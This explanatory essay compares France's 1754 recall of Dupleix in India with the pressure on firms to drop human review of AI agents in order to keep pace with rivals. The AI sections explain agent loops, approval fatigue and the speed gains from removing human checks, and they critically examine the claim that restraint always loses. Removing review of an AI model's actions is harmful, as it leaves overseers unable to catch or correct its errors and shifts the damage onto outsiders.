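# Restraining one's own agents under competition, from Dupleix's recall to AI firms

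## What does it mean to restrain one's own agents when a rival may not?

In 1754 France recalled Joseph-François Dupleix, the governor of its trading settlement at Pondicherry, on the south-eastern coast of India. Dupleix had been supplying troops to Indian allies in return for territory, in competition with the British at Madras. His successor signed a provisional treaty with the British governor of Madras. British forces took Pondicherry in 1761, and the peace of 1763 left France with trading posts and no prospect of an Indian empire. On a common reading, France restrained its most effective agent and lost southern India to the British, who did not restrain theirs.

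Firms that use AI agents face a similar choice. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as changing code, sending messages or placing orders. A firm can let its agents act immediately or have a person check their actions first. Checking takes time, so a firm that requires it may lose business to a competitor that doesn't, and may then drop the requirement. The French case is relevant to this worry only if the common reading of it is right and a trading company in the 1750s resembles a modern firm in the respects that matter.

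### Principals and agents

Economists and lawyers use the term "principal" for a person or body on whose behalf someone else acts, such as a company's directors or a firm's managers. An agent is a person or system that acts for a principal with some freedom of judgement, such as a colonial governor or a software system. A ship's cannon and a spreadsheet are not agents, because they have no such freedom.

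The economic side of this vocabulary goes back largely to Michael Jensen and William Meckling. Writing in 1976 with managers and shareholders in mind, they described agency as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives it some authority to decide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their definition to AI agents, along with their list of the costs of delegation. The principal spends money on monitoring, and the agent spends something on bonding, which means giving the principal security for its good conduct. The early English East India Company, for example, made its merchants sign bonds of £100 to £500 before they sailed. Some loss still remains because the agent makes some decisions differently from how the principal would have made them. Letting an agent do more on its own lowers the cost of monitoring, since the principal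 reviews less, but raises the remaining loss, since more can go wrong.

A principal can ease this trade-off with human managers by tying their pay to the principal's own gains. Incentive pay does not work on software, according to the same work, so a firm has to rely more on permissions and checks.

Requiring agents to get permission also has drawbacks. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user has to decide whether the agent must ask for consent, and how often. Suppose the agent finds a batch of stock at a good price at midnight. If it has to ask, another buyer may take the stock while the user sleeps. If it doesn't, the user may wake up owning stock that won't sell. The agent also often knows more about the situation than the principal does, so a principal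 who insists on deciding will sometimes refuse a profitable deal.

Restraint is a principal's decision to forbid, slow or undo actions by its agents that might benefit the principal. This definition excludes stopping an agent from doing something that could only lose money, which is ordinary good management and gives rivals no advantage.

### The two East India companies

The British and French East India companies were trading firms with royal charters and exclusive rights to their nations' trade with Asia. The historian Shovlin, in *‘No more victories! No more conquests!’*, describes them as the largest enterprises of their age. They governed fortified settlements under concessions from the Mughal emperor, whose dynasty claimed authority over most of India, but in the early 1750s they ruled little of the surrounding land. Madras and Pondicherry both lay in the Carnatic, the south-eastern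 coastal region. The Deccan, a larger inland region whose ruler is known as the Nizam of Hyderabad, lay to the north-west.

Both companies had private armies of European soldiers and Indian recruits under European officers. From the 1730s Mughal authority was weakening, and rival claimants fought over the provinces that broke away. A company could gain or lose depending on which claimant it backed, so governors could offer princes the troops that were first meant to protect trade. This gave governors a very wide range of options, most of which the directors had not foreseen.

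The directors were in Paris and London. In the English company's early days the voyage took about half a year each way, and in the 1750s it still took many months. A governor who asked for permission could expect to wait more than a year for an answer, and by then the prince he had asked about might well be dead. Directors could choose governors carefully, send general instructions and judge the results from the governors' own reports. Their only other control was recall, which was slow and came after the governor had acted.

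The agents also didn't want quite what the directors wanted. *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu 2005) treats the company as a principal-agent problem with multiple tasks, in which agents traded both for the company and for themselves. A director's order to hold back therefore reached men who had private reasons to carry on.

### What an AI agent does, and why it waits

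Distance made the companies' agents wait, but an AI agent may wait for someone in the same room because of how it works. *Sapien* (2026) describes an AI agent as a large language model paired with tools, functions that either gather information (reading an email, say) or change something in the world (executing a bank transfer). A control program gives the model the task and the history so far, and the model either selects the next tool or determines that the task is complete. If the model selects a tool, the control program runs it, adds the result to the history, and repeats the loop. If asked to make a transfer whose details are in an old email, the agent would look up the email, find the amount and the account, and call the transfer function. A chatbot built on the same model could only explain how to make the transfer.

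This loop can run with or without a person. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure the system, not on which tools it has. With the same access to a bank account, an agent can run without stopping or pause before every payment. This is awkward for competition because two rivals may buy identical software and differ only in a setting.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. A firm mainly has to choose whether to check the decisions about how the work is done.

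Human review is a person's check of an AI agent's action or output before it takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the broader term "human oversight" for all the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. A manager who reads the agent's log the next day is exercising oversight but not review, because the agent did not have to wait for her. Review can also be selective. For example, a firm might let its agent answer customers freely and require review only for refunds. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes pauses that designers fix in advance for certain actions from pauses that the coordinating program requests during the work, for example because costs are mounting or the agents' behaviour looks unusual.

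Where an agent does have to wait, it can work only as fast as people can check its output. For most of the history of software, checking kept up with writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls this a happy accident, since nobody had planned it. Coding agents now write code faster than engineers can read it. The same thing has happened outside programming, at least at Anthropic, where Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produced.

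As agents get faster, waiting for people takes up a larger share of each job, and removing the wait becomes more tempting. If an agent works on a job for *a* hours and waits *r* hours for people, the job takes *a* + *r* hours. Making the agent *k* times as fast reduces this to *a*/*k* + *r*, which never falls below *r*. This is a form of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 for machines with many processors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI research and cites a figure from Anthropic, whose Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If a ten-hour job has that split, doubling the agent's speed cuts it to nine hours, and an infinitely fast agent would still need eight. Removing the wait instead would cut it to two hours.

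The 80% figure does not support a much stronger conclusion than that. Some of the waiting is for a new instruction rather than a check, and an employee with several sessions open may lose nothing when one is idle. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, says that the study behind the figure does not discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business.

A firm can also speed up its reviews in a way that defeats their purpose. People who face a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi discuss as "approval fatigue". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that this can go on unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. A firm whose staff click "approve" without reading is barely restraining its agents, even if it has a review policy. If it keeps pace with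 its rivals, we can't infer from that whether a firm can restrain its agents and stay competitive.

### The argument in four steps

The worry about competition can now take a more exact form.

1. Restraint costs a principal speed or opportunity.
2. A rival that does not restrain its agents takes what the principal has given up.
3. The rival's gain lasts.
4. So principals that restrain their agents either lose or stop restraining them.

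Restraint prevents some gains almost by definition, but it also prevents losses, so the first step of the argument holds only if restraint sacrifices more than it saves. That depends partly on who would have borne the losses. If an agent's mistake harms outsiders, a firm can skip the checking and leave other people to deal with the damage.

The second step holds only if there is a prize that one side can take from the other. The taxes of an Indian province were such a prize, since two companies could not both collect them. A firm whose agent takes an extra day over the filing may have given up nothing that a competitor could take. It also matters how long the gain lasts. Revenue from one province could pay for the troops that took the next, but if the advantage comes from a setting in shared software, the slower firm can change its own setting as soon as it notices.

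The conclusion covers both principals that lose and principals that stop restraining their agents. The first are easier to see from outside, because they lose a market or a settlement falls. A principal that stops restraining its agents may survive, and the only trace may be that somebody turned off an approval screen. Anyone who tested the argument by counting failed firms would miss these cases.

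The steps also have to hold in the same case. Good evidence that review is slow in software firms, combined with good evidence that conquests endured in eighteenth-century India, does not make an argument about either.

Pistillo and colleagues come close to asserting the whole chain for one industry. They argue that the leading AI companies give up more and more by holding back on automation, and that they give up the most where an early lead could become permanent. For that last point they rely on Anthropic's forecast that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". Anthropic is one of the competitors, and it was predicting a lasting lead rather than observing one.

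### Whose restraint, and on what terms

The industry in that example is unusual because most firms that use AI agents do not make them. A deploying firm is one that uses AI agents in its business, such as the 58 companies whose staff gave interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026). An AI developer trains the models on which AI agents run. A deploying firm typically restrains the agents it uses by making them wait for review. Only an AI developer can delay the models it builds, by training or releasing them later.

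These sacrifices differ in how easily they can be reversed. An insurer that checks every claim its agent settles may annoy some customers, but it can relax the rule the next month. If AI developers are right that leads last, a developer that delays a model could lose ground it never recovers. A finding that insurers can review claims and stay competitive would therefore be weak evidence about whether developers can delay models and do the same, and a race among developers is weak evidence about insurers.

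The two overlap because AI developers are themselves heavy users of agents. According to Wilmers and colleagues, by August 2026 interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by its employees. In that respect Anthropic is like any other firm that deploys agents. But some of those agents do AI research, and making them wait for a person slows both their own work and the development of the model they are helping to build.

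It also matters whether restraint is unilateral, with no matching step by rivals, or joint, with rivals accepting it together by agreement or under a common rule. Both kinds occurred in 1754. The recall removed a French governor and left the British company's servants in place, whereas the provisional treaty was an agreement between the two sides, though it was never ratified in Europe. Shovlin writes that neither company wanted political domination in India and that, more urgently, neither wanted its rival to have it. A company with those preferences could sincerely welcome a limit on both sides but refuse the same limit for itself alone. The four-step argument is about unilateral restraint, because its second step requires a rival that is free to act. Under joint restraint, the danger is that the rival signs and then does not comply.

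## Why did France recall Dupleix in 1754?

Dupleix had traded in India for some twenty years before he turned to war. *François Joseph Dupleix* (1886), a biographical article, credits him with increasing the trading fleet of the French settlement at Chandernagore, in Bengal, from five ships to seventy-two in ten years. He took over Pondicherry in the early 1740s, under directors who wanted a large dividend and no local quarrels. Shortly before Britain and France went to war in 1744, the directors warned him that war was coming and, in the same dispatch, ordered him to halve his spending and stop fortifying the town. He kept fortifying it and put 250,000 livres of his own money into the work. A British force besieged Pondicherry in 1748 and failed to take it, so by the time peace came, Dupleix had disobeyed Paris on a question of survival and turned out to be right.

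### Troops in return for land

The peace left each company with an army that it could not use against the other and could not easily afford. One solution was to hire the army out. Lyall, in *The French in India under Dupleix*, describes a country full of potential customers, including usurpers, dispossessed heirs and captains with a thousand horsemen, none of whom were in a position to think far ahead. They knew how well such troops could fight, because in 1746 French troops had easily scattered the army of the nawab, the Indian governor of the Carnatic.

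Dupleix got his opening in 1748, when the first Nizam of Hyderabad died and his son Nasir Jang and grandson Muzaffar Jang both claimed the Deccan. Chanda Sahib, a general with ties to the Carnatic's former ruling family, wanted to be nawab there and joined forces with Muzaffar Jang. Dupleix lent them about 2,000 sepoys (Indian soldiers with European training) and some 500 European and African troops. Chanda Sahib promised to repay the sepoys' wages. In August 1749 the allies defeated and killed the reigning nawab at Ambur, where the French contingent did most of the fighting.

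The new rulers rewarded the French company with districts around Pondicherry and the port of Masulipatam, further north. The land brought in yearly revenue and gave the company jurisdiction over villages of weavers who made the cloth it exported. The revenue could pay for more troops, who could keep a friendly nawab in power, and his officials would leave French goods alone.

Dodwell (1920) argues in *Dupleix and Clive* that Dupleix had no larger plan than this at first. The larger plan followed a stroke of luck in December 1750, when conspirators among Nasir Jang's own commanders murdered him during a French attack on his camp. Muzaffar Jang became ruler of the Deccan and made Dupleix his deputy for everything south of the river Kistna. Dupleix sent his best officer, Bussy, to Hyderabad with 300 Europeans and 1,800 sepoys. Muzaffar Jang died in a fight on the way, and Bussy helped install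 another prince, Salabat Jang, who needed French soldiers just as badly.

Dodwell traces all the French money troubles to a weakness in this method. To get Chanda Sahib's army moving, Dupleix lent him cash against the taxes of particular districts. But in a war of succession, rival claimants could each grant or mortgage the same district, and only the winner's promises were worth anything. Dupleix therefore stood to lose every loan if he stopped before his candidate had won.

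It also alarmed the British at Fort St David, a settlement south of Pondicherry. One of the first grants included the villages around the fort, and the British expected the French to cut them off from the weavers inland. In October 1749 they decided to send soldiers to Muhammad Ali, the dead nawab's son, who held the fortress town of Trichinopoly.

### Dupleix's two defences

Dupleix's first defence was financial. According to Shovlin, he warned his superiors that trading profits could not cover the company's expenses, and that it would need tax revenue and therefore subjects. The argument had some merit, because the French company had been short of capital since its reconstruction in 1721. It borrowed every year to send out its cargoes and repaid the loans from that year's sales, so one lost season could have stopped its trade. A fixed income from land would have made it less vulnerable.

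Dodwell uses Dupleix's own accounts to test whether his wars could supply that income. Between June 1748 and April 1754 Pondicherry took in 63 lakhs of rupees (a lakh is 100,000) in bullion and 41½ lakhs in merchandise, and sent home cargoes worth 62½ lakhs. Dupleix spent the remaining 42 lakhs locally, about 7 of them on debts from the previous war. After making a generous allowance for the first year and adding the settlement's old revenues, Dodwell calculates that Dupleix spent about 7 lakhs a year over the next five years, when the normal figure was 2¼. The war therefore used up nearly 5 lakhs a year that the company had meant for buying goods, while Dupleix was assuring the directors that it cost them nothing. Without the war, he could have shipped home almost half as much again.

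Five years is perhaps a short time to judge whether territory is profitable, especially while a rival is fighting for it. Dodwell argues, however, that the Carnatic was too poor to repay a war against another European power, and that the British did no better at making it profitable. The French directors seem to have been less sure, since they later refused to give up the districts around Masulipatam.

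The second defence was that nobody could stay neutral. If the French had turned the Indian princes away, Dupleix argued, the princes would have got troops from the British, who would then have dominated the south. This is the second step of the argument about competition, that an unrestrained rival takes whatever the restrained side gives up. The case of Shahji fits it almost exactly. Shahji, a deposed ruler of Tanjore, a small kingdom south of Pondicherry, had asked the French to help him regain his throne. Dupleix was at war with Britain and refused. Towards the end of 1748 Shahji asked the British instead, and they agreed in return for a small coastal fort and their expenses. Lyall concedes that the British were the first to yield to the temptation to hire out their troops.

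Yet the British gained very little by backing Shahji. Nobody in Tanjore rose for him, and the first British expedition came back in disgrace. A second took the fort, which had no trade, came to terms with the reigning raja and left Shahji with a pension. The French were no worse off because Dupleix had refused to help Shahji and the British had helped him instead.

Dupleix's letters from the time also weaken his case. The neutrality argument comes from the defence he made afterwards. In 1750 he complained to the governor of Fort St David that Europeans had never before interfered when another European power was fighting an Indian one. He had left the British alone in Tanjore and expected them to do the same for him. If he had really believed that the British would arm any prince he turned away, he should not have been so surprised when they armed his own candidate's enemy.

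At most, the neutrality argument is a reason for having a friendly nawab in the Carnatic, not for Dupleix to claim the government of all southern India for himself. Dodwell thinks this claim did Dupleix great damage, because the British could not possibly accept it while they still had a foothold on the coast.

### From Arcot to Sadras

At the start of 1751, rulers backed by the French controlled the Deccan and most of the Carnatic, and only Muhammad Ali held out, at Trichinopoly. Chanda Sahib and the French marched south and trapped him and his British allies there. Robert Clive, then a captain in the British company's service, took about 210 men and a few sepoys to Arcot, the capital of the Carnatic, and occupied it. Chanda Sahib needed the taxes from the Arcot country, so he sent troops to retake the town. They besieged Clive from 4 October to 25 November 1751 but failed to dislodge him.

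The following spring Clive and his commander, Stringer Lawrence, trapped the French army on an island in the river beside Trichinopoly. Chanda Sahib tried to escape with the help of an enemy officer, but the officer broke his oath and betrayed him, and his captors beheaded him. The French commander, Jacques Law, surrendered in June 1752 with about 600 French soldiers. Pondicherry was now almost defenceless, and in Dodwell's view only the peace between Britain and France saved it.

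Dupleix fought on for two more years. He hired Maratha cavalry and made a deal with Mysore, whose chief minister promised 4 lakhs at once and 11 more when Trichinopoly fell. Late in 1753 he lost over 400 men in a night attack on the town's walls. In January 1754 the two sides met to discuss terms at Sadras, a Dutch trading post between Madras and Pondicherry. The French offered to make some provision for Muhammad Ali if the British would recognise Salabat Jang as ruler of the Deccan and release their prisoners. The British insisted that Muhammad Ali be nawab. The French delegates produced documents that appointed Dupleix governor of all the country south of the Kistna, and the British called them forgeries.

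Lyall treats this as a peace overture that broke down over Dupleix's claim to rule the Carnatic. Dodwell doubts it was ever meant to succeed, and he has the better evidence. On 31 December 1753, just before the conference, Dupleix wrote to Bussy that he did not want a settlement, because war in the Carnatic kept the British too busy to make trouble in the Deccan.

By then, the outcome no longer affected whether Dupleix would be recalled. Charles Godeheu, the commissioner France sent to replace him, had instructions dating from 1753. News took too long to reach France by sea for either the night attack or the failure at Sadras to have caused the recall, so the causes must be things that people in France already knew in 1753.

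### Why Paris lost patience

One reason for the recall was debt. In March 1752 the marquis d'Argenson recorded talk in France that the company was going bankrupt, and it was having trouble selling its shares. According to Lyall, the directors had propped up the company's credit for years with large, fictitious dividends, which they had to cut suddenly after 1746. Dupleix had not caused this weakness, but the company could not also pay for a long war. Lyall writes that when the directors learned from Pondicherry that they were two million francs in debt, they decided at once to recall him. By 1754 the company was close to insolvency and wanted large subsidies from the treasury, so its collapse would have damaged the state's credit.

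The company had also told Dupleix to stop. In 1752 its royal commissioner wrote to him that "peace is generally preferred to conquests", that the company did not wish to become a political power in India, and that it wanted only a few settlements to protect its trade. Shovlin, who quotes the letter, adds that the directors doubted whether an Indian empire would ever cover the cost of governing and defending it. Law surrendered only in June 1752, so the commissioner probably wrote before the news reached him. If so, officials in Paris wanted the conquests to end while they still believed that Dupleix was winning.

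In March 1753 the French foreign minister, Saint-Contest, told the British ambassador that Dupleix had received orders to behave like the head of a trading company. Dupleix did not change course, and ten months later his delegates were at Sadras with papers that made him ruler of the south.

Dupleix's own reports made the directors' disappointment worse. In 1749 he announced Chanda Sahib's victory, which delighted them because a grateful nawab meant new trading privileges. The next year he promised a speedy peace and played down the help the British were giving the other side. In 1751 he promised peace again, saying that only the helpless Muhammad Ali still resisted. Then the directors learned that Chanda Sahib was dead and an army had surrendered. Each report had persuaded them to wait longer, and Dodwell thinks that playing down the British did Dupleix serious harm. He was no more candid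 about his political aims. He told the company that the idea of making him ruler of the Carnatic came from Bussy, that it would keep the French there in perfect peace, and that it would save the company from having to send money for its purchases. Dodwell finds it most unlikely that Bussy had acted without Dupleix's instructions.

Private enrichment was another reason for the recall. French company rules had forbidden servants to take private presents since 1685, and decrees in 1750 and 1751 repeated the ban. But presents in the Carnatic and the Deccan were now larger than ever before. Bussy objected to leading the Deccan expedition until he received four lakhs, and Dupleix's stepson came back from it with 40,000 gold rupees, each worth sixteen silver ones. In 1750, thirteen French officers had deserted in the face of the enemy because they had not received the same bonus as their predecessors.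 When the company tried to enforce the ban, Dupleix replied indignantly that it only wanted to keep the rewards of other men's courage for itself. His reply embarrassed his friends, and people in Paris came to believe that everything at Pondicherry was for sale and that the company no longer controlled its own governor or troops.

The presents gave officers and officials one more private reason to want the war to go on. It would be unfair to conclude that Dupleix fought for the presents, since Dodwell points out that he staked his Indian fortune on the war and lost it.

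British diplomatic pressure finally prompted the recall, and one of Dupleix's own letters helped provoke it. In February 1752 he wrote at length to Thomas Saunders, the governor of Madras, to prove that the British were in the wrong. He was so pleased with the letter that he sent copies to Paris and suggested that the directors forward one to London, which they did. The British directors passed it to their government in January 1753, commenting that their company could hardly keep a footing on the coast if France supported such claims. The British ambassador in Paris took the matter up. In the talks that followed in London, the British company seems to have asked for Dupleix's removal, though nobody wrote the demand down. On 27 June 1753 the French ambassador, Mirepoix, told the Duke of Newcastle, one of the leading British ministers, that "between ourselves" the company could drop its article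 about Dupleix.

Dodwell infers that the British complaints had already influenced Machault, the French minister responsible for the company, and that he did not want to appear to be taking orders from London. Dupleix himself spread a story that the British had offered to recall Saunders in exchange. Dodwell found no trace of such an offer in the British papers, and the French historian Prosper Cultru found none in the French ones. France recalled Dupleix without any matching step by Britain.

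### The plan for neutrality

But France hoped to gain something by agreement. After hearing of Law's surrender, the French company had privately sent one of its directors, Duvelaer, to London with his brother to arrange a peace. From May 1753 the brothers met a committee of the British company, while Mirepoix talked to ministers. The negotiations lasted nearly two years.

The French envoys offered to recognise Muhammad Ali as nawab if he left them the fortress of Gingee, and to give up Dupleix's claim to rule from the Kistna to the southern tip of India. But they insisted on keeping the districts around Masulipatam, which would have made France a larger territorial power than the British would accept. Dodwell says, in effect, that the French company wanted to keep what Dupleix had won while escaping the trouble he had caused. The company evidently believed it could still gain from his conquests,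 so his recall was more than the removal of a governor who could only lose money.

The more ambitious proposal was for neutrality east of the Cape of Good Hope, so that the companies could stay out of wars between Britain and France. Dupleix had called neutrality impossible, but he meant staying out of the wars of Indian princes. Under the French draft, all ships east of the Cape, including the king's, and all company settlements would be neutral. The companies' merchant ships would be safe from capture even in European waters. The idea had a precedent from early in the century, when France and England were at war in Europe. The governors of Madras and Pondicherry had agreed not to attack each other, and the French had sent goods to Madras for safekeeping when they feared a Dutch siege.

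Under the scheme, Shovlin writes, the companies would also stand together against pressure from Indian powers, and both would stop trying to acquire territory, subjects and taxes. Alexander Hume, the former director who oversaw the talks on the British side, considered territory of little value and said his company wanted no conquests from the French. Such a bargain could have answered Dupleix's second defence, because if both companies had refused to lend troops, a prince whom one turned away could not have gone to the other.

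The British directors would have accepted the neutrality clauses almost unchanged, but their government refused. Britain had the stronger navy, and a treaty that kept warships from fighting in Indian waters would have removed its main advantage there while taking very little from France. The British company pressed ministers again in July 1753. In September the French offered to include the Dutch East India Company, and the directors nearly persuaded Newcastle, but the cabinet still refused. Dodwell thinks the cabinet was right, because the treaty would have prevented Britain from resisting any further French expansion in the Deccan. The two companies, which were the actual competitors, were close to agreeing on joint restraint in a future war, but the British government blocked the agreement because it expected to do better without one.

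Mistrust also undermined the talks. Mirepoix had assured Newcastle in June 1753 that France was sending only the usual reinforcements to India. But Godeheu was to take about 2,000 soldiers with him, and the British, who had learned that the preparations were larger than Mirepoix had said, readied a squadron of their own. Neither side wanted to give up an advantage it already held. Fighting between French and British colonists in North America overtook the talks before they were finished.

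### Who made the decision

Historians disagree about who recalled Dupleix. Lyall and Shovlin both say the French directors did, and Lyall adds that they acted when they heard about the debt. According to Dodwell, the ministry made the decision without telling the directors.

The sources conflict on whether French ministers or the company's directors recalled Dupleix. Lyall also says that French ministers sent Godeheu out, and he defends Machault against the charge of having thrown away an empire by the recall, a defence that would be odd if the directors had made the decision. Dodwell's introduction says that the French company recalled Dupleix because it was weary of an endless war. The company's constitution partly explains the confusion, because the company could appoint and recall its governors, subject to royal approval, but the Crown nominated all its directors.

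Dodwell's detailed account is still the more convincing. It is based on Cultru's work in the French archives, and it fits the diplomacy. Mirepoix, the king's ambassador, is unlikely to have given Newcastle a private assurance about Dupleix if a board of merchants had been deciding the matter. Godeheu's orders to go to India also came from a royal minister, Machault.

If the ministry decided to recall Dupleix, it had more to consider than how the company should compete with its rival. The directors had to think about dividends and debts. Machault did too, since the treasury backed the company, but he also had to consider the public finances and the danger that a private war in India might start a general one, for which France had the weaker navy. He could reasonably give up ground in the Carnatic that a director, looking only at the company's trade, might have wanted to keep.

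Two French ships anchored off Pondicherry on 1 August 1754, carrying the orders for Dupleix's recall. The siege of Trichinopoly was still going on. Mysore was running out of money, and the Maratha cavalry had taken three lakhs to abandon the French and go home. The British squadron had not yet arrived, so for the moment Godeheu had more European soldiers than his opponents. But his orders were to reach a friendly arrangement if he could. One of his first acts was to release a company of Swiss soldiers in British service, whom Dupleix had captured as they passed Pondicherry in boats.

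## What did the British do after the recall?

The common reading of 1754 is right only if the British pressed ahead after the French had stopped. It also matters whether the directors in London ordered an attack, which would mean the company had chosen to fight, or an officer in India attacked without asking, which would mean the company had only failed to stop him.

### The truce and the provisional treaty

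Godeheu's interest in peace varied with the number of British soldiers on the coast. He suggested a suspension of arms when he landed, then rejected the idea at the end of August, while he still outnumbered the British. British reinforcements began to arrive on 1 September. By mid-September he was proposing a three-month truce, which took effect on 11 October 1754.

A treaty was harder to reach. Godeheu claimed every district in the Deccan unless the British could prove that it affected their interests. He then withdrew from the conference just before it opened, arguing that nobody in India could settle anything. Saunders and his council refused to extend the truce without an agreement and sent two deputies to Pondicherry to demand a final answer. Godeheu accepted the British terms and signed at the end of December.

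Godeheu conceded a great deal on paper. The two companies were to have equal possessions in the Carnatic and along the coast to the north, where the French held far more. Both promised to stay out of Indian princes' quarrels. But the British directors had instructed Madras in April 1754 that neither side should hand over any territory until the two Crowns had approved a final treaty, and the provisional treaty followed that rule.

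The French therefore gave up nothing, and Dodwell points out that they did not withdraw a single garrison. Bussy stayed with the Nizam, Salabat Jang, commanding a force that Lyall puts at five thousand well-disciplined troops. The French also kept Masulipatam and four more coastal districts, which the Nizam had granted to Bussy late in 1753 to pay for his army. French territory as a whole was supposed to yield 68 lakhs of rupees a year, but the real income was probably much smaller. Estimates for Bussy's four districts ran as high as 31 lakhs, while he reported less than 11½ for the first year. He had his own reasons for giving a low figure, however.

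The day before he signed the treaty, Godeheu wrote to Bussy that it was only meant to gain time and that the French must not lose "an inch of territory". When war broke out in 1756, the French still held everything they had held when Dupleix handed over his government. In practice, France had removed one governor and stopped fighting the British in the Carnatic.

According to Lyall, Saunders warned the directors when he sent them the treaty that the French had the stronger army and far more influence with Indian rulers. He signed because he had orders to make a provisional peace and saw no prospect of winning outright.

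Historians disagree about whether the two sides ratified the treaty. Lyall writes that they did, and Shovlin that they never did. Shovlin is almost certainly right, because ratification would have obliged the French to hand over much of the northern coast, and they were still there in 1756. Lyall himself says that the treaty left the French with much more territory than the British, but that was true only of the interim arrangement.

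Even the interim arrangement caused trouble. Each company was to keep the districts it actually held, but they disagreed about which those were. The commissioners who met to settle this quarrelled so badly that their governors called them back after two months to calm down, and a second attempt got no further. Meanwhile, both sides were making decisions locally. The French moved into land near Trichinopoly that the British said belonged to Muhammad Ali, and the British sent an expedition to collect revenue in Madura and Tinnevelly, in the far south. The new French governor, Duval de Leyrit, protested that those districts belonged to his ally, the king of Mysore. George Pigot, who had succeeded Saunders, replied that neither the French nor the Mysoreans had set foot in them during the war.

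Bussy did not hold back either. In 1755 he accompanied the Nizam on an expedition against Mysore, the ally whose rights Leyrit was defending, and its king paid 52 lakhs to make them leave. On 31 December Bussy wrote to the French war minister to recommend an alliance with the Mughal emperor at Delhi.

### The plan to attack Bussy

The largest British breach of the peace would have been an attack on Bussy that the directors ordered. The company planned it during 1754, while the talks in Europe were stuck over the northern districts. It hoped to act with Balaji Rao, the leader of the Marathas, a power in western India that had already fought Bussy more than once. British troops were to march from Bombay, the east coast, or both. The company gave the command to Colonel Caroline Scott, who had support at court, and named Clive as his substitute. Clive was returning to India with royal artillery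 and infantry, and had been promised that he would succeed Pigot as governor of Madras.

The main despatches were dated March 1755 and reached Bombay in September. With news travelling that slowly, the directors could hardly have known about the treaty of the previous December when they wrote. But they knew they had told Madras to make a provisional peace. Within a year, they had ordered both a peace with the French and an attack on them.

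Britain's own agents stopped the attack. Richard Bourchier, the president of Bombay, assumed that the truce ruled out any hostilities against the French, and he did not approach Balaji Rao. According to the biography *Lord Clive*, Clive landed at the end of October and learned that Scott was dead and the expedition had been cancelled.

The council at Madras took the opposite view. The ship carrying its copy of the plan never arrived, so the council first heard of the plan from Bourchier. Pigot and his colleagues replied in November that the truce barred attacks in the Carnatic but contained nothing about the Deccan. If the Nizam went to war with Balaji Rao and the French helped the Nizam, they saw no reason why the British should not help Balaji Rao.

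Dodwell finds this reading of the truce a little too clever but thinks the policy behind it was sound, since Bussy's army was a standing threat to the British. The French were poorly placed to object. They had profited from the same omission, which left Bussy free to campaign while their enemies in the Carnatic could not attack them, and Godeheu later admitted that the truce did not cover the Deccan. The Madras plan is harder to reconcile with the promise to keep out of princes' quarrels, though Bussy was disregarding that promise too. He had predicted in October 1754 that neither side would keep it, because Europeans could dominate Indian rulers so easily and gained so much by doing so.

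Respect for the truce was probably only part of Bourchier's motive. Bombay used Clive's soldiers and a royal squadron under Admiral Charles Watson to capture Gheriah, a stronghold of pirates who had long preyed on Bombay's shipping. It then refused its Maratha allies a share of the plunder, even though Madras wanted their help against Bussy. Robert Orme, the Madras councillor who had argued hardest for the Deccan plan, wrote that Bourchier expected no credit in London for helping Madras.

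The British at Madras kept looking for a way to attack. In March 1756 Balaji Rao asked for British troops, and the Madras committee resolved to send him 200 Europeans and 1,000 sepoys. In May the Nizam dismissed Bussy, whose enemies at court had prevailed. The next month a letter arrived from the Nizam, also asking for British troops. The council promptly agreed to send him 400 Europeans and some artillerymen, although it had just been planning to fight him. By then duplicates of the directors' plan had reached Madras, so Pigot had their authority to drive the French out of the Deccan, but the directors had expected to do it with different allies.

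### The loss of Calcutta

The expedition was still getting ready when news came from Bengal, a rich province in the north-east. In June 1756 its young nawab, Siraj-ud-daula, had captured the British settlement of Calcutta, and many of his prisoners had suffocated overnight in a cramped guardroom. Before the attack, he had ordered the British to pull down their new fortifications, and they had answered that they needed to be ready for a French fleet. Dodwell thinks this answer made him fear that the Europeans would do in Bengal what they had done in the Carnatic.

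The Madras council had to decide without advice from London. Some members still wanted to go to the Deccan, which Orme attributed to their private interests. Others wanted to send only a small force because they correctly expected news of war with France at any moment. Orme persuaded the council to send every man it could spare. The expedition sailed on 16 October with 800 European soldiers and 1,000 sepoys, in addition to Watson's ships.

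Clive could join the expedition to recover Calcutta because he was not in the Deccan. Dodwell argues that if the British had committed their troops against Bussy by August, they could not have sent those troops to Calcutta. Bombay's refusal to attack had kept them free. This was luck, since nobody at Bombay could have foreseen events in Bengal, but it counts against the view that the British won by always seizing the first opportunity.

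The Madras council tried to keep control of its commander. It first offered the post to Colonel John Adlercron, who led a royal regiment, but he would not promise to return the troops if Madras needed them or to reserve a share of the plunder for the company. It then chose Clive and made him answerable to Madras for his military conduct. It gave him 4 lakhs of rupees and made him independent of the surviving Bengal council, which it did not trust.

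The rescue of Calcutta was a local decision. In August 1757 the directors complained about the precedent of entrusting so much money and power to one soldier, though they professed the highest opinion of Clive. He had already overthrown the nawab by then, but the news had not reached them. In November, more than a year after the fleet sailed, they approved the rescue and praised the care that Madras had taken.

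### The failure to keep Bengal neutral

Clive and Watson retook Calcutta on 2 January 1757. A month later Siraj-ud-daula returned with his army, and Clive attacked his camp in an early-morning mist. The British lost their way and suffered heavy casualties for so small a force, but the attack frightened the nawab into a treaty that restored the company's privileges and let it fortify Calcutta.

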